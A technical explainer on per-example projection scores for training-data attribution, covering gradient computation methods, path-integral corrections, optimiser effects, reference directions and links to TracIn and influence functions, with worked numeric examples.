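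Selecting layers may be better for finding related text, but that doesn't mean it gives better projection scores. The score is a sum over layers, so leaving layers out removes terms that may be positive or negative. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities much better than layer selection did. For paraphrases by the other model, the agreement was about 0.999 with vectors 1% of the original size. Random projection is therefore the safer choice for estimating $s_n$.

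Heo and colleagues learn which directions to keep and store one bit for each coordinate, plus a scale for each layer. This reduces the 62.4 GB gradient to about 116 KB. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 KB per example than the other compression methods did with 1,536 KB. However, they chose the directions to preserve influence-function scores, which give more weight to directions of low curvature. The projection score weights all directions equally, so the method would need a separate test for that score.

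Compression can also happen during training. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a method that rebuilds per-sample gradients during the ordinary backward pass and compresses them immediately, which avoids a separate pass over the training set.

### Subtracting losses

The simplest method subtracts each example's loss after the update from its loss before, which requires no gradients. It takes two forward passes and a second copy of the parameters. In TDDS, Zhang and colleagues use another stand-in, a KL divergence that measures how much the model's predicted probabilities have changed.

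| Method | Passes | Main memory cost beyond the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients one at a time | One forward and backward per example | The update and one gradient | Exact score |
| Gradients in parallel | One forward and backward per batch | Up to one gradient per example | Exact score |
| Linear-layer formula | One forward and backward per batch, if the update is available | The update, layer inputs and output errors | Exact score |
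| Forward-mode derivative | One forward per batch, at about three times the usual cost | The update and the current rates of change | Exact score |
| Compressed gradients | One forward and backward per batch, plus compression | A short vector per example | Approximate score |
| Loss difference | Two forward per batch | A second copy of the parameters | Actual change in loss |

The loss difference and the projection score are different quantities, even when both calculations are exact. If the parameters move in a straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta\theta$, then

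$$\ell_n(\theta) - \ell_n(\theta + \Delta\theta) = -\int_0^1 \nabla \ell_n(\theta + \tau \Delta\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta \; d\tau .$$

The loss difference is the sum of the projections along the whole path, using the gradient at each point. The projection score uses the gradient at the starting point for the entire path, so it is the first-order term of the loss difference.

The projection can be badly wrong even for a single parameter with the loss $\theta^2/2$. At $\theta = 1$ the gradient is 1, so for a step of −2.2 the projection predicts that the loss will fall by 2.2. The loss can't fall that far, because it starts at 0.5 and can't go below zero. The step takes $\theta$ to −1.2, where the loss is 0.72, so the loss rises by 0.22. It falls for the first 45% of the path, until $\theta$ reaches zero, and then rises.

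### Correcting the error along the path

Loss Change Allocation (LCA) reduces this error by measuring gradients at several points on the path. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced it to find which parameters were responsible for changes in the training loss. Projection scores and the first-order version of LCA can both be computed from a table with one row per example and one column per parameter, where each entry is the example's gradient for that parameter multiplied by the parameter's movement. Adding up a row and changing the sign gives the example's projection score, while averaging a column gives the parameter's first-order LCA. Other work divides the loss change along chosen directions in parameter space.

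To go beyond a first-order estimate, Lan and colleagues replace the starting gradient with a weighted average of the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. In the one-parameter example, the three gradients are 1, −0.1 and −1.2. Their weighted average is −0.1, and multiplying it by the step of −2.2 gives the correct rise of 0.22. Lan and colleagues divide a training step into smaller pieces if its error is still above 0.001, and they keep the total error for a run below 1%.

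In tests on four small image classifiers, the first-order estimate, which uses only the starting gradient, overestimated the total fall in loss by between 75% and 4,250%, while the corrected version was off by at most 0.27%. For ResNet-20, the first-order error averaged 0.01 per step, but the errors mostly had the same sign and added up to about 50 units of loss over 5,000 steps.

These errors are much larger than the error of under 10% that Wang and colleagues found for single steps on GPT-2. The difference probably comes partly from the learning rates, which were as high as 0.5 in the LCA experiments. Lan and colleagues also measured the loss on the whole training set, while each step followed a minibatch. The minibatch-specific part of a step has little first-order effect on the overall loss, but it still moves the parameters, which raises the loss through curvature.

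With the error kept small, Lan and colleagues found that learning was very noisy. In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that affected the loss helped lower it, and the same parameters helped at some steps and hurt at others. In ResNet-20 trained by plain gradient descent with momentum, the share that helped was 50.7%, and a typical parameter reversed direction about every seven steps.

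Across ten runs of ResNet-20, the first and last layers raised the training loss overall, while all the others lowered it. Keeping the last layer fixed at its initial values improved the final training loss. Lan and colleagues suspected that this layer lagged behind the others, so they reduced its momentum to make it respond to more recent gradients. The usual momentum of 0.9 corresponds to a delay of nine steps in the gradient information behind each update. As they shortened this delay to zero one step at a time, the layer went from raising the loss to lowering it, and its total effect changed almost linearly with the delay. In two networks trained on handwritten digits, all the layers lowered the loss. The ResNet-20 result is still a reason not to compute scores from the last layer alone, because those scores would have been negative on average over a run in which the loss fell.

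Lan and colleagues also found that layers tended to learn at the same training steps. In a three-layer network, 12 of the 20 steps at which each layer learned most were the same for all three.

LCA takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of the whole training set at every step. For ResNet-20, which has only 273,000 parameters, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU. Applying the same correction to the scores of a few hundred examples takes much less, because it needs only three forward-mode runs per batch, at the start, middle and end of the update.

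### What else changes the measured loss

The loss difference includes the effect of everything that changed between the two measurements. Data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips images during training, can change the image itself. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, so an example's loss can change even if the parameters don't. Lan and colleagues trained without augmentation to avoid the first problem. Wang and colleagues define their scores for the random choices made at each step, which in practice means reusing the same random seed. Switching off augmentation and dropout for both measurements also makes them comparable, but the scores then describe a slightly different loss from the one that training reduced.

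Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an example's loss depends on the other examples in the batch. Müller and colleagues note that per-example gradients are cleanly defined only without such interactions. In evaluation mode, the network instead uses running averages collected during training. These averages change as training proceeds but aren't part of $\Delta\theta$, so the loss difference includes their effect and the projection doesn't. Using the same averages for both loss measurements removes the mismatch.

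Comparing changes in loss fairly across examples requires a separate forward pass over all the examples with the parameters held fixed. The losses that training programs already log are not enough, because each is computed when the example's minibatch comes up, and the parameters differ from one minibatch to the next. Suppose an epoch has 50 steps. An example that comes up at step 3 of one epoch and step 48 of the next has 95 steps between its two losses, while one that comes up at step 48 and then at step 3 has only five. The first example's loss may fall more simply because more training took place in between.

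Rounding can also hide small changes in loss. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so a fall of 0.005 in a loss of 2.3 can disappear. Computing and storing the losses in 32-bit precision avoids this.

### Checking the score on a small sample

Before scoring a whole dataset, the projection can be checked against the loss difference on a few hundred random examples. Both calculations should use the same inputs, random choices and normalisation averages. The correlation between the two shows whether the projection ranks examples correctly, but it can miss a large error shared by every score. If every projection were exactly ten times the loss difference, the correlation would still be 1. It also helps to compare the mean projection with the mean loss difference and to report the share of examples where the two have the same sign.

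If the two disagree, repeating the comparison with half the update and then a quarter of it helps find the cause. The results for the loss $\theta^2/2$ at $\theta = 1$ are as follows.

| Step | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 2.2 | −0.22 | 2.42 |
| −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.495 | 0.605 |
| −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.399 | 0.151 |

If halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, the error comes from curvature, and splitting the update into shorter stretches or averaging gradients along the path will reduce it. If the error only halves, the projection itself is probably wrong, perhaps because the program left out a layer. If the error stays about the same, it usually means that something other than the parameters, such as the dropout pattern, changed between the two loss measurements.

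## Choosing the update direction

A projection score needs an update to project onto, and the choice of update determines what the score measures.

| Update direction | Where to take the example's gradient | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| One minibatch step | Just before the step | The step lowered the example's loss |
| One epoch | At the start, or at both the start and the end | The epoch's net movement lowered the example's loss |
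| A whole run | At checkpoints along the way | A step on the example would have moved the model towards where the run ended |
| A direction from outside the run | At the current parameters | A step on the example would move the model towards the chosen target |

### Steps, epochs and whole runs

A single step gives the most accurate score, because the parameters move so little that the linear approximation usually holds. But a ranking of the whole dataset by one step partly reflects which examples were in the minibatch. If all the gradients were orthogonal, for example, the examples in the batch would have positive scores and every other example would score zero.

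Over an epoch, every example takes part once, which removes most of that luck. But the parameters also move further, so it matters more where the gradient is computed. The epoch's effect on the loss can be estimated from the gradient at the start or at the end, and averaging the two scores cancels much of the error. In the earlier example with the loss $\theta^2/2$, the starting gradient predicted a fall of 2.2. The final gradient gives a rise of 2.64, and the average is the actual rise of 0.22. Averaging takes one more pass over the data and is exact whenever the loss is quadratic along the path.

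Over a whole training run, the parameters usually move too far for an example's gradient at the start or the end to predict the change in its loss. The starting gradients come from an untrained network, and by the end the examples that the model has learned best have gradients near zero, so they score near zero however much their loss fell. Scoring short stretches of training separately and adding the results gives a better estimate of an example's total fall in loss.

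The endpoint is still useful for analysing a finished run. At a checkpoint with parameters $\theta_t$, the remaining displacement is $\theta_T - \theta_t$, where $\theta_T$ is the final model's parameters. A high score along this direction means the example was pushing the model towards $\theta_T$. It doesn't mean that the next step lowered the example's loss, since that step may have gone in a different direction.

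### When parameters oscillate

Suppose one parameter alternates between steps of −1 and +1, while a second moves by −0.1 at every step. In any single step, the first parameter accounts for 99% of the squared length of the update. After ten steps, the first parameter is back where it started and the second has moved by −1, so the accumulated update is (0, −1). Single-step scores therefore mostly measure agreement with the oscillation, while the accumulated score measures agreement with the second parameter's slow drift.

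A loss of $\theta_1^2 + 0.1\,\theta_2$ produces this movement under gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. If $\theta_1$ starts at 0.5, its gradient is 1, so the step takes it to −0.5. The gradient there is −1, so the next step takes it back to 0.5. The first-order estimate predicts that each of these moves lowers the loss, although $\theta_1^2$ never changes.

| Stretch | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall |
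|---|---|---|
| First step | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Ten single-step scores, added | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Accumulated update over ten steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accumulated update over nine steps | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Here the longer stretch gives the better estimate, although shorter stretches are usually more accurate. The nine-step result is poor because the stretch ends halfway through an oscillation. Averaging the scores from the start and end gradients corrects the result to 0.09. A simple check on real data is to move the end of the stretch by one step and see whether the ranking changes.

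### Do the steepest-curving directions matter?

Real networks have something like the oscillating parameter. The Hessian of the training loss typically has a few large eigenvalues, which mark the directions of sharpest curvature, and many more close to zero. Researchers call the sharp directions the dominant subspace and the rest the bulk. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly in the dominant subspace, which has about as many dimensions as the dataset has classes. This suggested that learning might happen there too.

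Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the idea by projecting each update onto the dominant subspace before applying it, and the training loss stopped falling. They saw similar behaviour with momentum and adaptive optimisers, and they call the alignment between the gradient and the dominant subspace "spurious".

Later experiments gave similar results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, repeated the test on a transformer with 2 million parameters trained to classify sentence sentiment. Updates restricted to the two dominant directions made no further progress, while updates restricted to the bulk continued to lower the loss. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that switching to bulk-only updates did not change the training loss curve. Networks trained that way from the start often matched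 or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary training, though some runs diverged. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), keeping only the dominant part of the update also stalled training.

Zhou and colleagues then scaled each part separately. Enlarging the dominant part caused more spikes in the loss but had little effect on overall training speed. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, whereas tripling the whole update made it diverge. With the dominant part halved and the bulk part quadrupled, an image classifier reached in 50 epochs the test accuracy that the baseline reached in 200.

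A high projection score on one step may therefore mostly reflect movement that the following steps undo. An accumulated update is better for finding examples aligned with lasting progress. However, none of these experiments measured per-sample scores, and most used small networks.

One can separate the two parts without computing the Hessian. Zhou and colleagues found that the most recent 30 gradients varied far more in the dominant subspace than in the bulk, as one would expect if the parameters oscillate there. So they estimate the dominant directions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Because the subspaces are at right angles, an example's score is exactly the sum of a dominant part and a bulk part, and one can report both.

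*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) defines the "bulk" using the training Jacobian rather than the Hessian. The training Jacobian describes how the final parameters depend on the initial ones. The paper's finding that training confined to this bulk makes no progress therefore does not contradict results about the Hessian's bulk.

### How the optimiser changes the scores

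Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each entry of the update by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, and this rescaling is called the preconditioner. On the first step the estimate is the size of the current entry, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

For the three example gradients from earlier, gradient descent moves along −(2, 3), while Adam's first step moves along −(1, 1). The scores below omit the learning rate.

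| Example | Gradient | Gradient descent | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Example 2 had the highest score under gradient descent because it had the largest gradient for the second parameter, which moved furthest. When the parameters move equally, examples 1 and 2 tie.

The Adam scores are still valid first-order estimates of the change in each example's loss, because they use the actual update. But they are less informative about what would happen without an example. For instance, examples 1 and 2 have equal scores, even though removing them has different effects. Removing example 2 leaves a gradient sum of (1, 1), and Adam takes exactly the same step. Removing example 3 doesn't change the step either. Removing example 1 leaves a sum of (−1, 3), which reverses the movement of the first parameter.

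Momentum spreads an example's contribution over many steps. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, a gradient enters the current step with weight 1, the next with 0.9, the one after with 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 10, so only a tenth of the gradient's total contribution comes in the step that uses its minibatch. In an epoch of 50 steps, a gradient from the first step has made 99.5% of its contribution by the end of the epoch, but one from the last step has made only 10%, and the rest comes in the next epoch. An example's position in the epoch can therefore change its share of the epoch's update even if its gradient stays the same.

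Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and this movement doesn't come from any example. Suppose the parameters are (10, 0) and weight decay shrinks them by 1%, which adds (−0.1, 0) to the update. With gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, this changes the three scores from 0.6, 0.8 and −0.1 to 0.9, 0.9 and −0.3. The new scores correctly describe how the whole movement affects each loss, but the difference comes from weight decay rather than the data. To study how the examples affected one another, one should subtract the weight-decay term from $\Delta\theta$ before projecting.

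### Assigning an AdamW update to its examples

AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, combines all of these effects. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that divides AdamW's updates among the training examples. The paper states the formula for a model's predictions and shows that it also works for losses.

For one step $s$, let $\bar g_n$ be the gradient of example $n$'s loss, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new. The fall in that loss is exactly

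$$\bar g_n \cdot \Big( \sum_k u_{s,k} + \alpha_s \lambda \theta_s \Big),$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $u_{s,k}$ is the contribution of training example $k$:

$$u_{s,k} = \sum_{i \le s} \frac{\alpha_s (1-\beta_1)\, \beta_1^{\,s-i}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}} \; \frac{w_{i,k}\, g_k(\theta_i)}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}} + \epsilon} .$$

The sum runs over the steps whose minibatches included example $k$. Each gradient is the one computed during training, at the parameter values of that step. The weight $w_{i,k}$ is the example's weight in the batch loss, and the momentum coefficient $\beta_1$ shrinks the contribution of older gradients. The denominator is the preconditioner, where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula splits the projection of example $n$ into one term for each example that contributed to the update and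 one for weight decay.

In practice, the average gradient needs a numerical approximation. With 10 points per step, the formula reproduced 99.7% of an image classifier's decisions but only 74.8% of the decisions of a transformer trained on modular addition. With 100 points, it reproduced all of both models' decisions.

The transformer is also an example of how large the weight-decay term can be. It was trained with very strong weight decay, and it memorised its training data long before it could solve new problems. Near the end of training, when it had learned to generalise, weight decay influenced its predictions more than the training examples did.

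The assignment is exact only if we treat the preconditioner as given. The preconditioner also depends on the examples, through a running average of squared batch gradients, but Eichin and colleagues don't divide this average among the examples. There is no obvious way to divide it, because Adam sums the examples' gradients before squaring. For the first parameter in the three-example set, the squared sum is $(3 + 1 - 2)^2 = 4$, which is less than the square of example 1's entry alone, $3^2 = 9$.

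Exact assignment also requires access to every training step. If only occasional checkpoints are available, the saved optimiser state contains the combined momentum of earlier gradients but no record of which examples they came from. The momentum's total effect is still measurable. Eichin and colleagues suggest estimating an example's missing share by multiplying its direct contribution by the sum of the momentum weights over the skipped steps.

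They did not apply this correction in their largest test, on EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each of 37 checkpoints, they simulated one update on a new batch of 3,072 text sequences. The scores matched the resulting changes in loss almost perfectly, but they describe the simulated updates and don't show which of the original training texts mattered. The influence of the momentum term changed sign from one measured step to the next, which is further evidence of oscillation.

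Eichin and colleagues caution that the scores are not causal. In their tests, the scores predicted the effects of training on different subsets of the data about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, another attribution method, but none of the methods did well. The scores are also slow to compute. A full set for their two small models took about 20 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU.

### Pointing towards a reference model

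The direction doesn't have to come from the training run. Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, use the direction from the current parameters to those of a better model. Their Mimic Score is the scalar projection

$$m_{n,t} = \frac{-g_n(\theta_t) \cdot (\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_t)}{\|\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_t\|} ,$$

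where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ contains the reference model's weights, usually from the last layer only. Huang and colleagues give high-scoring examples more weight in each minibatch, then combine the scores from the whole run to decide which examples to keep.

The first tests of the method used six image datasets with 40%, 50% or 60% of the labels corrupted. The average test accuracies for full fine-tuning were as follows:

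| Corrupted labels | Ordinary training | Weighting by gradient length | Weighting by Mimic Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.7% | 47.0% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 61.9% | 33.7% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 53.3% | 40.2% | 54.2% |

The averages don't show some of the method's failures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, accuracy at 60% corruption was 24.0% with the Mimic Score and 59.3% with ordinary training. The combined scores still detected the wrong labels in that dataset well, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of at least 92.6%. The problem was probably how the method weighted examples during training, not the information in the scores.

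The comparison also favoured the Mimic Score, because the reference models had trained on the same datasets with the correct labels. Someone who had those labels wouldn't need to search for mislabelled examples. The experiment shows that a good reference direction can separate them from clean examples, but it doesn't show how often such a direction will be available.

A more realistic test used image–caption pairs from the web to train CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The reference was a public CLIP model trained on 1.4 billion pairs. Weighting by Mimic Score raised the average result on 38 tasks from 0.131 to 0.146 with about 10 million pairs, and from 0.254 to 0.258 with about 100 million. Training also converged in 20.7% fewer steps.

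The Mimic Score did much worse as a filter than the standard CLIP score, which measures how well a caption fits its picture. In the larger dataset, the top 30% of pairs by Mimic Score gave an average of 0.268, compared with 0.321 for the top 30% by CLIP score. Removing the pairs with the lowest Mimic Scores from the CLIP selection reduced it from 30 million pairs to 25.3 million and barely changed the average, which was 0.322.

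The gains may be modest partly because the weights of two separately trained networks don't correspond. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, moves a network to a different point in parameter space without changing its behaviour. A reference model's last layer is adapted to that model's own features, and a model trained from scratch may have arranged its features differently. The direction should be more informative when both models started from the same pretrained weights.

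A reference direction also reflects the data used to train the reference model. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on filtered datasets and used the Mimic Score to guess which pairs each model was trained on. For one filter, the guesses overlapped with the real training set by 42.6%, compared with 28.4% for a random selection. A high score can therefore mean that an example resembles the reference model's training data, whether or not it would help the new model.

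### From aligned weights back to pretrained weights

The target can also be a model that one wants to avoid. Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data sometimes weakens its earlier safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, suspected that some examples pull the model back towards its state before that training. They tested this with the direction

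$$r = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}},$$

and took the gradients of 500 ordinary instruction-following examples at the aligned weights.

Across all the parameters, the cosines were only about 0.006. Bach and colleagues therefore computed them separately for parts of the network, keeping the 1,000 parameters in each part that safety training had changed most. In selected parts of the final layer, these cosines correlated with the lengths of the examples' gradients, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.41. The correlation was not significant in the middle layers of either model they tested.

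The differences behind these correlations are small. In one part of a Qwen model's final layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for the 20% of examples with the longest gradients and 0.104 for the middle 20%. In a Llama model, the final layer as a whole had a correlation of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The published formula may also have the wrong sign. It uses the gradient $g_n$, but gradient descent moves the parameters along $-g_n$. As written, a positive cosine with $r$ means that a step on the example would move the model away from its pretrained weights, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This may only be a notation error, but anyone repeating the analysis should check the sign, for instance by taking a small step and measuring the distance to the pretrained weights.

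Bach and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary, and their method selects examples by gradient length, not direction, keeping those close to the median. After a Qwen model was fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, harmful requests succeeded 18.4% of the time if the examples had the longest gradients and 5.8% if their gradients were of moderate length, compared with 2.1% before fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that gradient length predicts the loss of safety in their setting, but the result may have a more ordinary explanation than a pull towards the pretrained weights. The examples with long gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with moderate gradients. Bach and colleagues attribute the long gradients to a mismatch between these terse answers and the aligned model's wordier style.

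### When is a cosine small?

In two or three dimensions, a cosine of 0.006 would mean that two vectors have almost nothing to do with each other. In a billion dimensions, that isn't necessarily so. A cosine between vectors of length 1 is a sum of one product per dimension. With $d$ dimensions and random entries, each product has a typical size of $1/d$ and is as likely to be positive as negative, so most of them cancel. The sum has an average of zero and a typical size of

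$$d \text{ random terms of size } \tfrac{1}{d} \;\Rightarrow\; \sqrt{d} \cdot \tfrac{1}{d} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this is about 0.000026. A cosine of 0.006 is more than 200 times larger.

Selecting a few parameters makes cosines look bigger partly because it raises the level expected by chance. With 1,000 parameters, that level is about 0.032, so the Qwen cosine of 0.119 is nearly four times as large. Bach and colleagues found a smaller cosine, 0.029, over all the weights in the same part of the layer. But for any set of more than about 17,000 weights, 0.029 is a larger multiple of the chance level than 0.119 is for 1,000. The correlation with gradient length was also higher with all the weights, 0.50 rather than 0.41.

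Random vectors are too weak a baseline, however, because real gradients are far from random. If two vectors have nearly all their length in the same 10,000 parameters, chance gives cosines of about 0.01, so a cosine of 0.006 is unremarkable. Randomly flipping the sign of each entry in the update gives a better baseline, because it keeps the size of each parameter's change and randomizes only its direction.

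A stricter baseline is another real, similar update. Gradients in the same network often share strong directions, so an example's gradient may align with almost any update. For an epoch, one could use the update from a run that started at the same parameters but trained on different data. For the safety direction, one could fine-tune the pretrained model on something unrelated to safety and use the resulting change in weights. An example is specifically connected to the chosen direction only if its gradient's cosine with that direction is clearly higher than its cosines with these alternatives.

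Examples that took part in the update need one more correction, because self-influence raises their cosines. If a batch contains $b$ orthogonal gradients of equal length, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{b}$ with their sum, due entirely to its own presence in that sum. The cosine is 0.1 for a batch of 100 and about 0.0045 for a full batch of 50,000. Subtracting an example's own contribution from the update before projecting removes this effect.

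## How projection scores relate to influence functions

A projection score doesn't show which training examples caused an example's loss to fall. TracIn divides the score among the training examples, while influence functions and unrolling estimate how the final model would have differed if one of them had been left out of training.

### TracIn as a breakdown of the score

For a query example $q$, which can come from inside or outside the training set, Garima and colleagues define the influence of training example $n$ as

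$$\text{TracIn}(n, q) = \sum_{t:\, n \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_n(\theta_t) \cdot g_q(\theta_t) ,$$

where $B_t$ is the minibatch of $b$ examples at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The sum covers the steps whose minibatch included $n$. An example with a positive total is a proponent of the query, and one with a negative total is an opponent.

For a single step of plain gradient descent, adding these terms over all the training examples gives

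$$\sum_{n \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_n \cdot g_q = -g_q \cdot \Delta\theta = s_q .$$

The projection score of $q$ is therefore the sum of its one-step TracIn values. For the earlier full-batch step with summed gradients, these values are the entries of the pair table multiplied by the learning rate. Computing the projection takes one inner product per query, while computing every TracIn value separately takes one for every pair of examples.

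Exact TracIn scores require replaying the run step by step. Garima and colleagues therefore also give a version, TracInCP, that needs only $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(n, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \; g_n(\theta_{t_i}) \cdot g_q(\theta_{t_i}) .$$

This assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. On the digit network, scores from one mid-training checkpoint agreed with the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

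To test TracInCP, Garima and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, giving each the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. They then ranked all the images by self-influence, using only the last layer. The top 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while the top 20% of an influence-function ranking contained less than half. But TracInCP's self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths, so the experiment tests gradient length. It doesn't show that inner products between different examples' gradients are accurate, or that the scores predict the effect of removing an example from training.

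### What an influence function estimates

An influence function starts from a trained model whose parameters $\theta^*$ minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Let $H$ be the Hessian of that average loss, and suppose example $n$ gets slightly more weight, so that training now minimises the average loss plus $(\epsilon/N)\,\ell_n$. The gradient has to be zero at the new minimum. To first order, the shift $\delta$ in the parameters satisfies

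$$H\delta + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\, g_n = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = -\frac{\epsilon}{N}\, H^{-1} g_n .$$

If $f$ is some measurement of the model, such as the loss on a query, it changes by $\nabla f \cdot \delta$. Leaving out the factor $\epsilon/N$ gives the influence function in its original form,

$$-\nabla f \cdot H^{-1} g_n .$$

The formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes removal instead. It sets $\epsilon = -1$, which makes the change in $f$ equal to $+\frac{1}{N}\nabla f \cdot H^{-1} g_n$. When $f$ is a loss, a positive value means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example was helpful. This matches the sign of TracIn. Published scores use both conventions and often omit the $1/N$, so it helps to check their definitions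 before comparing them.

Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be an ordinary inner product of two gradients. The inverse Hessian divides the component along each direction by the curvature in that direction, so a component along a direction with curvature 0.01 counts 100 times as much as an equal component along a direction with curvature 1. This makes sense for a minimum, because the same small push moves the lowest point of a shallow valley much further than that of a steep one.

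The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the minimum doesn't have to be unique. At a strict local minimum, the formula predicts how that minimum would move. But training usually stops before reaching any minimum, and the Hessian of a neural network often has zero or negative eigenvalues. People use the final parameters anyway and add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal (damping) so that they can invert it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to capture.

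### At a minimum, every full-batch score is zero

At an exact minimum the per-sample gradients sum to zero. A full-batch step of plain gradient descent then leaves the parameters where they are, and

$$s_n = \eta\, g_n \cdot G = 0$$

for every example. The influence of an example on its own loss, $\frac{1}{N}\, g_n \cdot H^{-1} g_n$, is still positive if its gradient is nonzero and every direction curves upwards.

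A model with one parameter predicts the same number for 100 examples, and its loss is half the squared error. The best prediction is the mean of the correct answers. At that prediction, an example whose correct answer is 3 above the mean has a gradient of −3, a loss of 4.5 and a full-batch score of zero. Training without this example would move the mean about 0.03 farther from it and raise its loss to 4.591. The influence function predicts a rise of $3 \times 3 / 100 = 0.09$, close to the true 0.091.

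The score is zero because the example's own gradient pushes the parameter in one direction and the other 99 gradients together push it back by the same amount. TracIn's breakdown would show both effects, but the projection score shows only their sum. Low scores late in training are therefore poor evidence that an example doesn't matter. With minibatches, the parameters keep moving even near a minimum, so the scores fluctuate instead of staying at zero.

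### Following a removed gradient

Influence functions estimate a training example's influence at the optimum that training reaches, while TracIn sums the example's influence over individual training steps. Unrolling connects the two by tracking how each gradient step affects the rest of training.

Suppose one step leaves out example $n$'s gradient. After that step, the parameters differ from those of the real run by $d = (\eta/b)\, g_n$. The next minibatch is the same in both runs, but its gradient is slightly different because the parameters are. The difference between the two gradients is about $Hd$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss. After the next step, the gap between the runs is

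$$d - \eta H d = (I - \eta H)\, d .$$

Each later step multiplies the gap by another such factor. If we remove the example from every step that used it, the final parameters shift by

$$\sum_{k:\, n \in B_k} (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1}) \, \frac{\eta_k}{b}\, g_n(\theta_k) .$$

The inner product of this shift with the query's final gradient estimates the change in the query's loss. The formula is still a first-order approximation, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that it doesn't require training to have converged.

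One direction at a time, the calculation is simple. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and suppose an example contributes the same gradient $g$ to each of ten steps (ignoring the factor $1/b$). If the curvature along this direction is a constant $h$, the contributions form a geometric series:

$$0.5\,g \sum_{i=0}^{9} (1 - 0.5h)^i = \frac{1 - (1 - 0.5h)^{10}}{h}\; g .$$

The table compares this exact result with two approximations. The influence function replaces the fraction with $1/h$, while the other approximation ignores curvature and adds up ten contributions of $0.5g$.

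| Curvature | Effect of removal after ten steps | Influence function | Ignoring curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999g | 1g | 5g |
| 0.2 | 3.26g | 5g | 5g |
| 0.01 | 4.89g | 100g | 5g |

With a curvature of 1, each step halves the effect of earlier contributions, so only the last few contributions matter by the end, and the influence function is almost exactly right. With a curvature of 0.01, each step removes 0.5% of the earlier effect, so nearly all of it remains after ten steps. The influence function is then about 20 times too large because it describes the effect at the minimum, which training can't reach in ten steps.

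Which approximation to use depends on the product of the learning rate, the number of steps and the curvature. The influence function is accurate when this product is well above 1, and ignoring curvature is accurate when it is well below 1. At exactly 1, as in the middle row, both estimates are 54% too large. For 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the product equals 1 at a curvature of 0.001. A neural network usually has some directions with curvature above such a threshold and others below it, so neither approximation works for the whole gradient. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between one-step rankings and rankings based on the new optimum.

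Both approximations can also fail completely. If the curvature is −0.1, each step amplifies earlier contributions by 5%. The true effect after ten steps is 6.29g, but the influence function gives −10g, which has the wrong sign. The approximations also fail when the curvature is too high for the learning rate. In the earlier example with loss $\theta_1^2 + 0.1\,\theta_2$, the factor $1 - \eta h$ is −1 for the oscillating parameter, so the effect of removing a gradient changes sign at every step and never fades.

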